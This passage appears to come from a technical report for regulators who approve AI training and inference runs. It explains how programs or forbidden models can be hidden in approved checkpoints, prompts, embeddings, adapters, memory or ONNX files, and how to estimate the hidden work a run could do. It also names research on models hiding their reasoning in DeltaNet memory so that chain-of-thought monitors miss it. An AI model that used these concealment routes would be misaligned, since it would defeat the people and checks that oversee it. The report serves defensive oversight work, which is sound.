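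All the numbers in this calculation have to stay within 256. Let ℓ be the lowest value that z can take and u the highest. The largest number in the formula is u − θ + 1, which may be too large if the threshold θ is low. In that case, the compiler uses a mirrored formula that tests whether z is below the threshold, and its largest number is θ − ℓ. These two numbers add up to u − ℓ + 1. If the range u − ℓ is at most 511, their sum is at most 512, so at least one of them is no greater than 256 and the corresponding formula is exact.

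The design of the inner model keeps every range below this limit:

- The first hidden layer has 4,096 neurons. Each adds up 24 whole numbers between −7 and 7, one for each of the last 16 characters and one for each of 8 memory lookups. The sum has a range of 24 × 14 = 336.
- The second and third hidden layers have 2,048 and 256 neurons. Their weights are −1, 0 or 1, and each neuron has at most 500 weights that are not zero. Since the inputs are 0 or 1, the range is at most 500.
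- The output layer gives each of 64 possible characters a score between −128 and 128. Any two scores differ by at most 256, so the host can compare them exactly.

To find the highest score, the compiled layers compare all 2,016 pairs of characters. A character wins if it beats the other 63, which the layers compute as an AND of 63 comparisons. If two characters tie, the one that comes first in the list wins.

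A model with only 16 characters of input can't keep a story consistent for long, so Chawla and Dhiman added the 8 memory lookups. Each is a table recording which character last followed each short sequence. If "y" followed "Lil" earlier in the story, the table for three-character sequences supplies "y" as a candidate the next time "Lil" appears. The tables use the same exact DeltaNet memory as Qwenputer. Different sequences sometimes share a row and overwrite each other's entries, but this made predictions only slightly worse.

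Always choosing the character with the highest score made the inner model repeat itself. In sample stories, 64% of 16-character stretches had appeared earlier in the same story. The compiled version adds a small number from a table to each score before choosing, which reduced that share to 4%. The table replaces random sampling and repeats every 128 characters. Because it is fixed, the same opening always leads to the same story.

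### What the merged model does

The inner model takes up 40 compiled layers, which come before the host's 24. Each character of a story has its own type of token, separate from the tokens for ordinary text. When the merged model processes ordinary text, the compiled layers add zero and the host works as usual. When it processes a story character, the compiled layers determine the next character and switch off the host layers' contribution.

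A small program outside the network decides whether the host or the inner model should answer a message. It prompts the host to judge whether the user is asking for a story, and compares the host's scores for "yes" and "no". If "yes" scores higher, the host writes an opening sentence and the inner model continues it. In a test with 60 messages, the program sent all 30 story requests to the inner model, but also 4 of the 30 other messages, including one that asked about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

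Chawla and Dhiman checked the compiled model against a separate version of the inner model running in ordinary whole-number arithmetic. In runs of 300 characters, the two produced exactly the same text. The construction gives reason to expect the same in longer runs, though Chawla and Dhiman did not test every possible sequence.

The host also behaved almost as before. Chawla and Dhiman had the original and the merged model each write 32 tokens for each of 16 prompts, always choosing the most likely token, and the texts were identical for 15 prompts. In a second version, with Qwen3.5-4B as the host, 11 of 16 were identical. The compiled layers add exactly zero to ordinary text, so the remaining differences probably come from rounding, because the host's numbers now sit in a larger state that the code rescales. The sample is small, but it suggests that an approver who tested only the host's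 ordinary conversation could easily miss the second model in the checkpoint.

The price of direct compilation is a weaker inner model. Chawla and Dhiman tested their story generator and stories260K on the same 2,000 children's stories and measured how well each predicted the next character:

| | QwenPU | LM² |
|---|---|---|
| Inner model | stories260K | Chawla and Dhiman's story generator |
| Inner model's weights | 260,000 | 5.7 million |
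| Host tokens per character | About 25,000 | 1 |
| Bits per character (lower is better) | 0.894 | 1.145 |

A score of 1.145 bits means that the model gave the correct character a probability of about 45% on average (geometric mean), while 0.894 bits corresponds to about 54%. The LM² story generator did worse although it has about 22 times as many weights. Chawla and Dhiman suspect that the whole-number thresholds, the short window and the simple way the first layer combines characters are responsible, but they did not test these causes separately. The generator starts to mix up a story's characters after a few sentences.

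The comparison slightly favours QwenPU, because QwenPU runs stories260K with weights rounded to 4 bits, while the score comes from the original, more precise weights. The two systems also differ in width and depth and ran in different ways, so the difference in tokens does not mean that LM² is 25,000 times as fast. On one Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre chip, LM² wrote 85 to 90 characters per second when the software skipped the host's own layers during a story. An earlier build that ran every layer wrote about 7 characters per second.

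LM² is limited to a model that its makers trained for the purpose, and an existing language model would not meet the method's restrictions on weights and neurons. Its makers do not claim that the method would work for larger models or other architectures. QwenPU is slower but more general, since its processor can run any network that fits in its memory. Embedding an existing model would therefore require something like QwenPU, or a new inner model trained to imitate the existing one under LM²'s restrictions. Nobody has shown that such training works for a capable model.

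Training the inner model took 73 minutes on a single L4. Even at the chip's full 16-bit speed, that is less than 10^18 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would start requiring approval. The low total reflects the model's small size more than a gap in the rule, because a powerful inner model would still need a large training run before anyone could compile it.

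### Why people built these systems, and how much they add to a checkpoint

Nobody built any of these systems to deceive an inspector. Agrawal calls Qwenputer a fun experiment and published its code and weights. Chawla and Dhiman wanted to combine a general model and a specialist in one file for cases where the specialist cannot run as a separate online service. They concede that a small separate model on the same machine might need fewer resources, but they did not compare the two setups.

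Agrawal also wrote two follow-up articles to *Qwenputer* about what the method means for safety. One argues that models with DeltaNet layers can learn to keep their reasoning in that memory, where monitors that read the chain of thought would not detect it. The other proposes compiling monitoring tools into a model's weights so that the model cannot tamper with them.

The additions make the checkpoints much larger. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.5-4B takes up about 8 gigabytes and Qwen3.5-0.8B about 1.6:

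| System | Host | Size of the merged checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwenputer | Qwen3.5-4B | 18.8 GB |
| QwenPU | Qwen3.5-4B | 26.7 GB |
| LM², main version | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18.1 GB |
| LM², second version | Qwen3.5-4B | About 56 GB |

Much of the growth comes from the wider state. The main version of LM² needs 5,632 numbers per token, compared with 1,024 in the original Qwen3.5-0.8B. All the host's matrices have to grow to match, and their new entries are mostly zeros that still take up space. LM² also adds 8,192 tokens to the vocabulary. An approver who knew the host's published shape would notice such changes without reading any weights. The download page for divagr1925's *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer*, uploaded by Agrawal, lists 9 billion weights for a model with "4B" in its name. However, the builders had no reason to hide their additions, so these sizes don't show how large an addition has to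 be.

Compiled parts may also become common in models that nobody has reason to suspect. In *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026), AI agents write small modules directly into weights and attach them to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The modules include a calculator, an error detector and a memory that lets the model try a problem again. They raised a 600-million-weight model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 41% to 55% without further training. If developers adopt such methods, an approver who finds compiled weights in a checkpoint will have reason to ask what they do, but not enough to refuse the request.

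## Where the program can be stored: weights, prompt, memory or model file

A processor built into a network's weights runs whatever program it receives, so fixing the weights doesn't determine which program will run. Percepta's interpreter reads its program from the input text, and Qwenputer's driver loads software into the network's memory. A program can also be stored in the table that encodes the input, in a small add-on file, or in the model file's own list of operations.

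### A program in the prompt

A prompt is the text that a network receives before it starts to write. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single transformer of fixed size can compute anything a Turing machine can, given the right prompt. The weights are the same for every task, and each task has one prompt that works for every input.

A Turing machine can have any number of states, so no fixed alphabet has a token for each of them. Qiu and colleagues therefore designed a machine that is easier to write down. It has two tapes of 0s and 1s, called A and B, and seven kinds of instruction: halt, move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the current cell is 0, and jump if it is 1. A jump gives the distance to its target as a row of plus or minus signs. With this trick, 23 tokens are enough to write any program. For example, this program flips one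 bit:

| Number | Instruction | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | If the cell on tape A is 1, jump to instruction 3 | A? + + + @ |
| 1 | Write 1 on tape A | A1 |
| 2 | Halt | # |
| 3 | Write 0 on tape A | A0 |
| 4 | Halt | # |

The network runs the program by writing a log in its chain of thought. If the cell holds 0, the network logs that the jump did not happen, then "write 1" and "halt". If the cell holds 1, the network logs a jump of three, then "write 0" and "halt". It works out the next instruction and the contents of each cell from the log, using the same kind of attention lookup as the Turing machine simulations described earlier. The input is also formatted as a log, as if an earlier program had just written the input onto the tape.

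The method is efficient in theory. If a Turing machine takes t steps, the fixed network needs at most about t log t tokens, or about t if the machine has no more than two tapes. A transformer with weights made for one task needs about t, so for a million steps the fixed network needs at most about 20 times as many tokens.

These formulas leave out a constant that depends on the program and can be large. A two-tape machine with 15 working states turns into 406 instructions. A jump across most of them takes about 400 tokens, so one step of the machine can take that many. The proof also uses hard attention and needs very precise numbers. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the match scores the network must tell apart may differ by only about 10^-15, close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. Someone who wanted to run programs in practice would choose a design like Percepta's.

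A program can also move from the prompt into the weights. The method in *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) runs a model on the same examples with and without an instruction. At each layer, it measures how the instruction changes the output of attention, then calculates a change to the weights that has a similar effect. The patched model works without the instruction in its prompt, so an approver who read only the prompts would miss the instruction.

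### A program in the input encoding

Before the first layer, the code converts each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in a table called the embedding. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, prove that changing this table can be enough to change the program. With its other weights fixed, one network can exactly imitate any transformer that has the same number of layers and attention heads, up to a chosen width.

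The fixed network needs a much longer list of numbers per token than the networks it imitates. A token's information can take many routes through a transformer, each passing through one attention head in every layer. For every route, the embedding stores what the imitated network's matrices would produce from the token. The fixed matrices, which contain only 0s and 1s, select the right part of the list at each layer.

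A network with H heads in each of L layers has H^L routes. Two layers of four heads have 16, and Liu and colleagues needed 1,024 numbers per token for a network of that shape. Eighty layers of 64 heads have about 10^144 routes, far too many for any computer. Liu and colleagues also prove that every method that copies the imitated network's attention patterns needs at least H^(L/2) numbers per token, which is still far too many at that depth. A different kind of imitation might need fewer, but nobody has found one, so for now this is a way to reprogram only small, shallow networks.

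Liu and colleagues show that random fixed matrices almost always work at the same width, so the matrices don't have to be carefully designed, although rounding may cause problems with unlucky draws. The proofs cover attention-only networks and extend to some common feed-forward blocks, but not to layer normalisation with learned settings, which most language models use in some form.

They also tested whether training could find suitable embeddings, training only the embedding and the table that produces the output and leaving everything between them fixed. On bracket checking, the designed network scored 100% and random ones averaged 94.4%. A harder task was to find the previous occurrence of a letter, take the letter after it, and repeat this up to four times. On this task, the attention-only networks scored 29% to 39%, where guessing would give 20%. With layer normalisation and the usual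 connections that carry each state past a block, the designed network scored 100% and the random ones 86% to 96%.

The embedding is normally part of the checkpoint, so an approver who fixes the whole checkpoint fixes the embedding too. But some software lets users bypass the embedding with a soft prompt, which consists of lists of numbers entered in place of tokens. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that soft prompts can make even a single random attention layer approximate any function in a broad class, and that longer prompts give better approximations. An approver should therefore ask whether the software accepts anything other than tokens.

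### A program in working memory

Loom keeps its program in a grid of 155 × 1,024 numbers, which the software feeds back into the network after every forward pass. Of the grid's 1,024 columns, 32 are scratch space, 64 hold data and 928 hold one instruction each. The network has 4.7 million weights. In each pass, the network fetches the current instruction, reads the data it refers to, carries it out and moves on to the next.

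All 22 kinds of instruction share a single layer that subtracts. To add 5, the earlier layers prepare a subtraction of −5, and to copy a number, they prepare a subtraction of 0. Sharing this layer is part of the reason Turkcan needed only 8 layers.

The same weights can run a Sudoku solver or the game *Snake*, depending on the grid's initial contents. A compiler translates programs written in a subset of C. Each instruction consists of three 10-bit addresses, so a program that fills all 928 columns takes up about 3.5 kilobytes. *Snake* has 210 instructions and needs about 84 passes to update the game once, which takes a little under a second at about 10 milliseconds per pass on a gaming graphics card.

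An inspector would be suspicious of Loom's weights, because 99.9% of them are zero and the others take only 27 different values. The inspector could conclude that the network is a processor, and perhaps work out its instruction set. But the weights contain no trace of *Snake* or Sudoku, so the inspector would also need the starting contents of the grid to identify the program.

### An interpreter that came out of training

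Training can also produce an interpreter, as it did with Papailiopoulos's SUBLEQ computer, and the resulting weights have no signs of a compiler. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues designed a small programming language, MicroPy, and trained a 10-layer transformer with 59.5 million weights to run it. MicroPy has procedures, conditions, recursion and data that a program can change, which is enough to express any computation.

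The network runs a program in small steps. Each step either looks something up, such as the value of a variable, or replaces an expression with a simpler one, such as "if true then a, else b" with "a". MicroPy has only a limited set of such steps, so Xu and colleagues trained the network on examples from random, meaningless programs that covered all of them. When a procedure finishes, the software deletes its intermediate steps and keeps only the result, so that long runs fit into a window of 4,096 tokens.

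They then gave the network human-written programs that copied and flipped bits, added and multiplied binary numbers, and checked and solved small satisfiability problems. The network predicted every token correctly across about 225,000 steps. The longest run took 7,552 steps, about 60 times as many as any program in training. This doesn't guarantee that the network will never make a mistake, and it can't handle programs whose current data exceed the window. Still, it is a far more reliable interpreter than most people would expect training to produce.

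A truthful record of this network's history would show only gradient descent on meaningless programs. By the usual estimate, training took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fiftieth of the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval. The approver could not learn from the record or the compute estimate what programs the network will run.

### A program in an adapter

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a fixed network behaves. The most common kind, LoRA, stores two thin matrices for each large matrix in the network, and the software adds their product to the large one. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the two thin ones might each hold 64 × 1,000 numbers, for a total of 128,000 instead of a million.

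In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) use adapters as programs. A user describes a task in plain language, such as deciding whether a message is urgent. A language model with 4 billion weights rewrites the description and adds a few examples. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model of the same size to turn the result into an adapter of about 23 megabytes. The adapter runs on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights that never change. The researchers compare this fixed model to a CPU.

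When Qwen3-0.6B received only a description of each task, it answered correctly 9.8% of the time. With an adapter for each task, it scored 73.8%, compared with 68.7% for the much larger Qwen3-32B working from a prompt. None of these tasks had appeared in training, but they came from the same AI-generated collection as the training tasks. On 1,618 descriptions from real users, Qwen3-0.6B with adapters scored 50.7% and Qwen3-32B scored 51.9%. An approver who tested only the fixed model would have seen the 9.8% score and badly underestimated what the model could do with an adapter.

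An earlier version of the system stored each program in the key-value cache, the working memory where a language model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In a smaller comparison, this version scored 50.4%, while adapters of the same size scored 56.5%. The compiler filled 64 positions of the cache directly, without any text that would produce them, so an approver who records prompts should also ask whether the software can load a saved cache.

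Software can switch adapters between requests, so a request for approval to run a network has to list them all. With ProgramAsWeights, an approver could also check where an adapter came from, because anyone can download the compiler, *paw-4b-qwen3-0.6b*. The approver could run it on the declared description and rewritten task and see whether it produces the same file, apart from rounding. No such check exists for an adapter that someone trained privately.

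### A program in the model file

An approver can usually read a network's code separately from its weights. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for moving networks between software packages, puts both in one file. The file lists operations, and a general program called a runtime carries them out. The list can include loops and branches, as in an ordinary programming language.

*CHIP-8 in ONNX* uses these features to imitate a simple game machine designed in 1977. The file is about 40 kilobytes and contains a processor made of roughly 600 standard operations inside a loop, with no neural network. On each turn of the loop, the runtime calculates the result of every possible instruction and keeps the result for the program's current instruction. *RV32I CPU in ONNX* does the same for RISC-V and runs machine code from an ordinary C compiler.

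*Doom on ONNX* is an 8.4-megabyte file that lets an unmodified runtime play a recorded demo of the 1993 game. A run of 80 million processor instructions took 10.8 hours on a laptop and produced 74 frames, about one every nine minutes. Much of the delay comes from the runtime copying all 8 megabytes of the processor's memory whenever the game writes to it. A better runtime could avoid this copying and run the game faster.

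The runtime is an interpreter, so approving it, like approving Python, gives little assurance about the programs it will run. An approver who concluded from its source code that it only runs neural networks would be wrong about this file. Keeping the model file unchanged isn't enough here either, because the sample code for *Doom on ONNX* loads the processor's starting memory, including the game's code, from another file and passes it in as an input. With different contents in memory, the same model file would run a different program.

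But a list of operations is much easier to read than weights. The operations have names, and a loop around hundreds of bit operations looks nothing like a language model. An approver could refuse files with loops and branches, or accept only lists that match a known architecture.

That check would not catch a program in the weights of a standard architecture. In *torchwright-doom-e1m1-80x50*, the developer physicsrob drew a scene from *Doom* with the unmodified architecture of Phi-3, a Microsoft language model. Standard language-model software runs the network without special code. The program is divided between 34 gigabytes of weights and an accompanying prompt. The network writes one 80 × 50 pixel picture as 7,007 tokens.

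### The objection that every chatbot takes instructions

If a prompt counts as a program, every chatbot is a general-purpose computer, and an approver who worried about this would have to refuse them all. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) strongly support this objection in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They extended the earlier result for Gemini 1.5 Pro to Meta's Llama 4, which correctly applies all 1,857 rules of a universal machine when given one fixed prompt. They then took networks with random weights and trained only a code that translates the machine's symbols into network inputs and the network's outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, these networks also applied all the rules. They conclude that training makes a network easier to program but isn't what makes it universal. A rule against universal networks would therefore exclude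 nearly every network, including untrained ones.

The objection is right about universality, but an approver should care more about how much exact computation a network can do per token. An ordinary chatbot does very little. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, asked four language models to run 116 random Turing machines one step at a time, explaining seven smaller steps for each. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell below 25% accuracy from 60 steps onwards. In the paper's sample response, GPT-5.4 wrote roughly 200 words to carry out a single step.

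None of the four is among the best models now. Newer ones are probably more reliable, but they would still spend hundreds of tokens on a step if they worked this way. Qwenputer carries out a whole processor instruction exactly in a few tokens, so a prompt for it can hold a useful program. An ordinary chatbot given the same program in a prompt would run it slowly and make many mistakes.

A prompt of a million tokens holds about 2 megabytes, which is too little to fit a forbidden model of several gigabytes. The prompts of an ordinary chatbot are therefore a minor concern for an approver who wants to exclude forbidden models, unless the software also gives the model a large memory or tools that run code.

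An approver who wants to prevent a particular use, such as weapons design, has more reason to consider prompts. A capable language model can help design weapons in response to plain English requests, without simulating any machine. For this approver, what people ask the model matters more than whether anyone has hidden an interpreter in its weights.

### What to fix or record in each place

| Where the program is | Examples | What the approver has to fix or record | Difficulty |
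|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tracr, LM² | The whole checkpoint | Easy to fix, very hard to read |
| Embedding or soft prompt | Fixed Universal Transformers | The embedding table, and any numbers that users enter in place of tokens | Easy for the table, harder for soft prompts |
| Prompt | The transformer by Qiu and colleagues, MicroPy, Percepta's interpreter | Every prompt, including text that software or tools add | Hardest |
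| Working memory | Loom, Qwenputer | The starting contents, and everything that software loads later | Hard, because software may not keep a copy |
| Adapter | Program-as-Weights | Every adapter, and which requests use it | Easy if there are few |
| Model file | Doom on ONNX | The list of operations, and any program that comes in as input | Easy to fix, and the easiest to read |

Prompts are the hardest to fix in advance because most of them don't exist yet when the approver decides. In a public service, they come from millions of people who expect privacy, and fixing them beforehand would make the service useless. Limits on inputs, or records to check afterwards, can be enough, but only if the approver has first established how efficiently the network turns a prompt into exact computation.

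## Estimating how much undeclared work a run could do

An approver who can't read the weights can still estimate how much a hidden program could get done:

hidden work = tokens in the run × useful inner operations per token

A useful inner operation is one step of the hidden computation. If the hidden program is a neural network, each step multiplies an input by one inner weight and adds the result to a sum. The approver then compares the amount of hidden work with the amount the rule forbids.

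The number of tokens depends on chip time. An ordinary "dense" model reads nearly every one of its weights for each token, as *Libtt* (2026) notes, and does two operations with each. Dividing the operations available by twice the number of stored weights therefore gives the most tokens that the chips can process. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and then only that part counts.)

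The estimates below are rough calculations from published figures. Except where noted, the builders of these systems did not make them. The estimates ignore the compute that attention requires and assume that chips run at full speed, so they tend to overstate the hidden work.

### A week on sixteen chips

Suppose the request is for sixteen H100 chips for a week, or about 10^22 FLOP, and the approver suspects that the checkpoint hides a forbidden model with 70 billion weights. Chawla and Dhiman estimate that one host token covers about 6 weight operations of the inner model in QwenPU, which emulates a processor, and about 1.26 million in LM², which doesn't. (LM²'s inner model has 5.7 million weights, but its first layer looks up only one table entry per input and ignores the others.) With two bytes per stored number, the week comes to:

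| | QwenPU | LM² |
|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers in the checkpoint | 13.4 billion | 9.1 billion |
| Useful operations per host token | 6 | 1.26 million |
| Stored numbers per useful operation | 2.2 billion | 7,200 |
| Host tokens in the week | 370 billion | 550 billion |
| Useful operations in the week | 2.2 trillion | 7 × 10^17 |
| Tokens from a hidden 70-billion-weight model | 32 | 10 million |

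With QwenPU's method, the hidden model would write a sentence or two in the week, which an approver could ignore, but with LM²'s overhead it would write about as much text as a hundred novels.

But LM²'s method, as it stands, couldn't hide a model that large. At 7,200 stored numbers per operation, the checkpoint would need about 500 trillion numbers, which take up a petabyte. An emulated processor keeps the hidden model's weights in its memory, so the checkpoint doesn't grow with the number of operations, but the hidden model then runs at QwenPU's speed.

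Chawla and Dhiman caution that their counts don't measure the host's arithmetic, energy use or speed, partly because looking up a number and adding it takes less work than a decimal multiplication. The overhead also depends on the software. An L4's memory delivers about 300 gigabytes per second, so at 85 characters per second, LM²'s faster mode can read at most about 3.5 gigabytes per character. This lowers the overhead from 7,200 stored numbers per operation to at most 1,400.

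The week's total also assumes that the chips process many texts at once, reusing each weight they read. A program can't spread its steps across texts in this way if each step depends on the one before. For a single text, *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) estimates the time per token as the size of the weights divided by the memory's speed. Willison (2023) quotes 1,935 gigabytes per second for Nvidia's A100 chip, so QwenPU's 26.7-gigabyte checkpoint could produce at most 72 tokens per second. At 53,000 host tokens for each token of the inner model, one inner token would take about 12 minutes. QwenPU's own demonstration is faster because its software runs only the processor's layers. An approver should check both how much work the run could do in total and how many dependent steps it could complete in sequence.

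### Emulating an ordinary processor

Tzamos reports that Percepta's interpreter generates 30,000 tokens per second. At five tokens per instruction, that is about 6,000 instructions per second. One core of an ordinary processor carries out about 3 billion instructions per second, so the interpreter would take a year to do what the core does in about a minute.

Even with many copies running at once, an H100 would execute instructions more slowly than a single ordinary core. Each instruction takes five passes through Percepta's roughly 64,000 weights, or 640,000 operations, so an H100 could carry out at most about 1.6 billion instructions per second across all copies. That is half the speed of one core, and a server has dozens. Larger networks need even more computation per instruction. Loom applies 4.7 million weights to each of 1,024 columns, or almost 5 billion multiplications per instruction.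 Qwenputer's checkpoint holds about 9.4 billion numbers, and each instruction takes several passes.

Without Percepta's special search software, writing a million tokens would take about 500 billion comparisons per attention head instead of roughly 20 million steps. An approver can therefore make long runs much slower by allowing only standard attention code. This doesn't work against every design. Loom's state never grows, and Turkcan points out that each of its steps takes the same amount of computation however long the run is.

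Emulating a processor therefore wastes nearly all of the hardware. Someone who wants to run an ordinary program can buy an ordinary processor, which rules on AI chips don't cover. An approver can usually ignore the computing power of a hidden processor, unless the forbidden work needs little computation. Six thousand instructions per second are enough to encrypt a short message or decide when a model should misbehave.

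A network can run some non-AI computations more efficiently. If each step of a simulation multiplies a matrix with few zeros by a list of numbers, a layer can do this with little waste, although 16-bit precision would make many simulations too inaccurate. But if each of 8,192 points depends on only five others, most of the matrix is zeros, and the layer performs about 1,600 multiplications for each useful one.

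### A forbidden model in the approved architecture

The waste disappears if the forbidden computation is a transformer of the approved shape. The operator loads the forbidden weights instead of the declared ones, and the chips perform the same operations either way. In the week on sixteen chips, a forbidden model with 70 billion weights could generate about 71 billion tokens, as many as if the operator had declared it.

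This takes no special skill. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, will run any checkpoint whose matrices have the names and sizes its code for the architecture requires.

The forbidden model can also be smaller than the approved one. Its owner can fill the unused parts of each matrix with zeros and make the unused layers add nothing. Chawla and Dhiman used zeros this way to put Qwen into a wider network. A model with half the width and half the layers has about an eighth of the weights, so running it this way takes about eight times as much compute as running it alone. The owner can avoid this extra compute by training the forbidden model in a popular shape from the start.

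Adapters also add almost no computation. ProgramAsWeights reports about 100 milliseconds per call for its small model with an adapter. If the software adds the adapter's matrices to the model's own before the run, the model does no extra arithmetic.

To enforce a ban on particular models, the approver has to know which weights are running. Estimating hidden work or metering the computation doesn't help, because the permitted and forbidden runs use the same amount of computation.

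### How attention can take a training step

Training inside a forward pass falls between these two cases. The network's own weights stay fixed, but its layers train a second, smaller model on data in the input. The simplest example is an inner model with one weight, w, which predicts y = w × x.

Suppose the weight w starts at 0 and the input contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 3 and x = 2 with y = 6. The correct weight is 3. Gradient descent multiplies each example's error by its x, averages the results, multiplies that average by the learning rate and adds it to w. The errors are 3 and 6, so the average is (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 2 = 7.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, w becomes 1.5, and the prediction for x = 4 is 6.

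An attention layer can reach the same prediction without explicitly computing w. For the token with x = 4, the layer scores each example by multiplying the example's x value by 4, which gives 4 and 8. It then multiplies each example's y value by its score and adds the results: 4 × 3 + 8 × 6 = 60. Multiplying 60 by a stored weight of 0.1, the learning rate divided by the number of examples, gives 6.

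The same layer also replaces the examples' y values with the errors that remain after the step, 1.5 and 3. A second layer repeats the calculation with these errors and adds 0.1 × (4 × 1.5 + 8 × 3) = 3 to the prediction, raising it to 9. Each further layer halves the distance to the correct answer, 12.

This construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. It uses attention without softmax, so the scores multiply the values directly. They also trained such layers on random problems with ten inputs, and a trained layer behaved almost exactly like the one with calculated weights. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that the best possible single layer for problems of this kind carries out one step of gradient descent, which is one reason for the match.

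A transformer with more layers can train more complicated inner models. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer with 2L layers can approximate L training steps on a two-layer neural network. A decoding loop can replace the extra layers. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) shows this with a one-layer transformer that outputs updated weights for the inner model at every step. The transformer's error was still falling between 10 and 40 steps, but the inner model had only ten weights, and the loop fed back numbers instead of words.

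### Training a language model during inference

The inner model can also be a real language model. Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, designed a host called TinT that runs an inner transformer, trains it on the first part of the input and uses the updated version on the rest, all in one forward pass. The host is only eight to ten times as large as the inner model:

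| Inner model's weights | Host's weights |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.2 billion |
| 350 million | 3.4 billion |
| 1.3 billion | 10.8 billion |
| 2.7 billion | 21.8 billion |

Earlier designs would have needed trillions of weights for a far simpler inner model. A network can't change its own weights during a forward pass, so TinT keeps the inner model's weights in extra positions at the start of the context, where attention can read them and the layers can compute new values for them. Panigrahi and colleagues saved more space by approximating the gradients. TinT ignores how changes in the inner model's attention scores would affect the error, and in each attention layer it updates only the matrix that determines what information attention passes on.

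The approximate training worked about as well as ordinary training. On seven classification tasks with 32 examples each, the 125-million-weight inner model averaged 50.5% without training, 76.4% after approximate training inside TinT, and 74.6% after ordinary training.

TinT's 1.2 billion weights take about 2.4 billion operations per token, while an ordinary training step on 125 million weights takes about 750 million. The overhead is roughly a factor of three, or somewhat more with the extra positions, compared with a factor of 2.2 billion for QwenPU. An approver therefore can't dismiss training inside a forward pass as too slow.

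A long training run would be much harder to hide. Panigrahi and colleagues stopped at three steps because every step adds layers to the host. The updated weights also disappear when the software clears the context, and writing them out would take about 118 million tokens, assuming 125 million weights of 16 bits each and 17 bits per token. Software could copy the weights directly from one pass to the next, but an inspector could find the code that does it. TinT's attention also lets tokens in the training part attend to later ones, which the code of an ordinary language model doesn't allow.

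Most later work trains the model openly during inference. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the software updates some of the model's real weights by gradient descent as it reads a long text. According to *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), one step that updates all the main matrices on a 100,000-token text takes about as much compute as generating 120,000 tokens, so the paper recommends updating only the matrices that produce attention's queries. An inspector looking for a backward pass would find one in both methods.

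Other architectures build small training steps into the forward pass, as the DeltaNet layers in ordinary Qwen3.5 models do. *SWGDN* (2026) explains that such a layer treats its table as a small model that predicts a value from a key. Each update is one gradient step on the prediction error, with the write strength β as the learning rate. With the gate fully open, a β of 0.5 therefore halves the error.

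*MoNe* (2026) trains an inner memory in every layer. Each update needs only that layer's intermediate values, so checking for a backward pass through the whole network would not reveal the training.

A rule against all gradient steps during inference would ban an ordinary Qwen model. A more useful rule would limit the size of the inner model and forbid the software from saving the inner model's weights after the run.

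### How far the overhead could fall

The figures for hidden language models are the least stable. LM² appeared within weeks of QwenPU and does about 200,000 times as many useful operations per host token, though its inner model was specially trained. Chawla and Dhiman then cut its checkpoint from 22 to 18.1 gigabytes, mainly by no longer giving every hidden neuron its own place in the network's state.

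Much of the remaining waste is multiplication by zero. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes running a compiled circuit and its host as separate blocks, so that the software skips the zeros between them. The circuit then adds only 0.039% to 0.056% to the arithmetic, or about one operation for every 2,000 of the host's. Running the blocks separately requires different code, so an approver can keep the overhead high by approving only the standard dense code. Compilers can also work without an interpreter, as Tracr does. Percepta Core lists a newer tool that compiles programs directly into weights.

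If a network runs a program by writing out the result of each instruction, there is a theoretical minimum number of tokens it needs per instruction. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, study an idealised ordinary computer whose numbers have w bits, where w grows with the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. Writing a w-bit number takes a number of tokens proportional to w, because each token comes from a fixed vocabulary. Their method reaches this minimum for programs without multiplication or division, and needs about w² tokens per instruction for programs with them.

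For a run of a million instructions, w is about 20, so the method needs about 20 or 400 tokens per instruction, ignoring constant factors. Simulating a Turing machine could take up to a million tokens per instruction, because the head may have to cross the whole tape to reach a memory cell. Percepta's five tokens per instruction are close to the minimum, though with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each 32-bit number would fit in two tokens instead of four.

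Li and Wang list as an open problem whether a transformer of fixed size and precision can simulate a Turing machine using a constant number of tokens per step.

None of these results limits how much work a forward pass can do. LM² does over a million useful operations for each token it generates, and a forbidden model that uses the approved architecture wastes no computation. The only firm limit is the amount of arithmetic the chips can do in the time requested.

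For hidden neural networks and hidden training, an approver should therefore assume no overhead unless something else about the request rules out the efficient methods. Even a large overhead gives less protection when the request is large. If someone found a way to train with LM²'s overhead of 7,200, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two years, instead of about three hours. The approver can worry less about ordinary programs, because even if a new compiler made Percepta's interpreter a thousand times as fast, it would still be 500 times slower than a single ordinary core.

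## What inspecting and testing the weights can establish

An approver who holds the declared weights can read them, run them on test inputs, or try to prove something about them. Each method can expose a hidden program, but none can rule one out for every checkpoint.

### Rice's theorem

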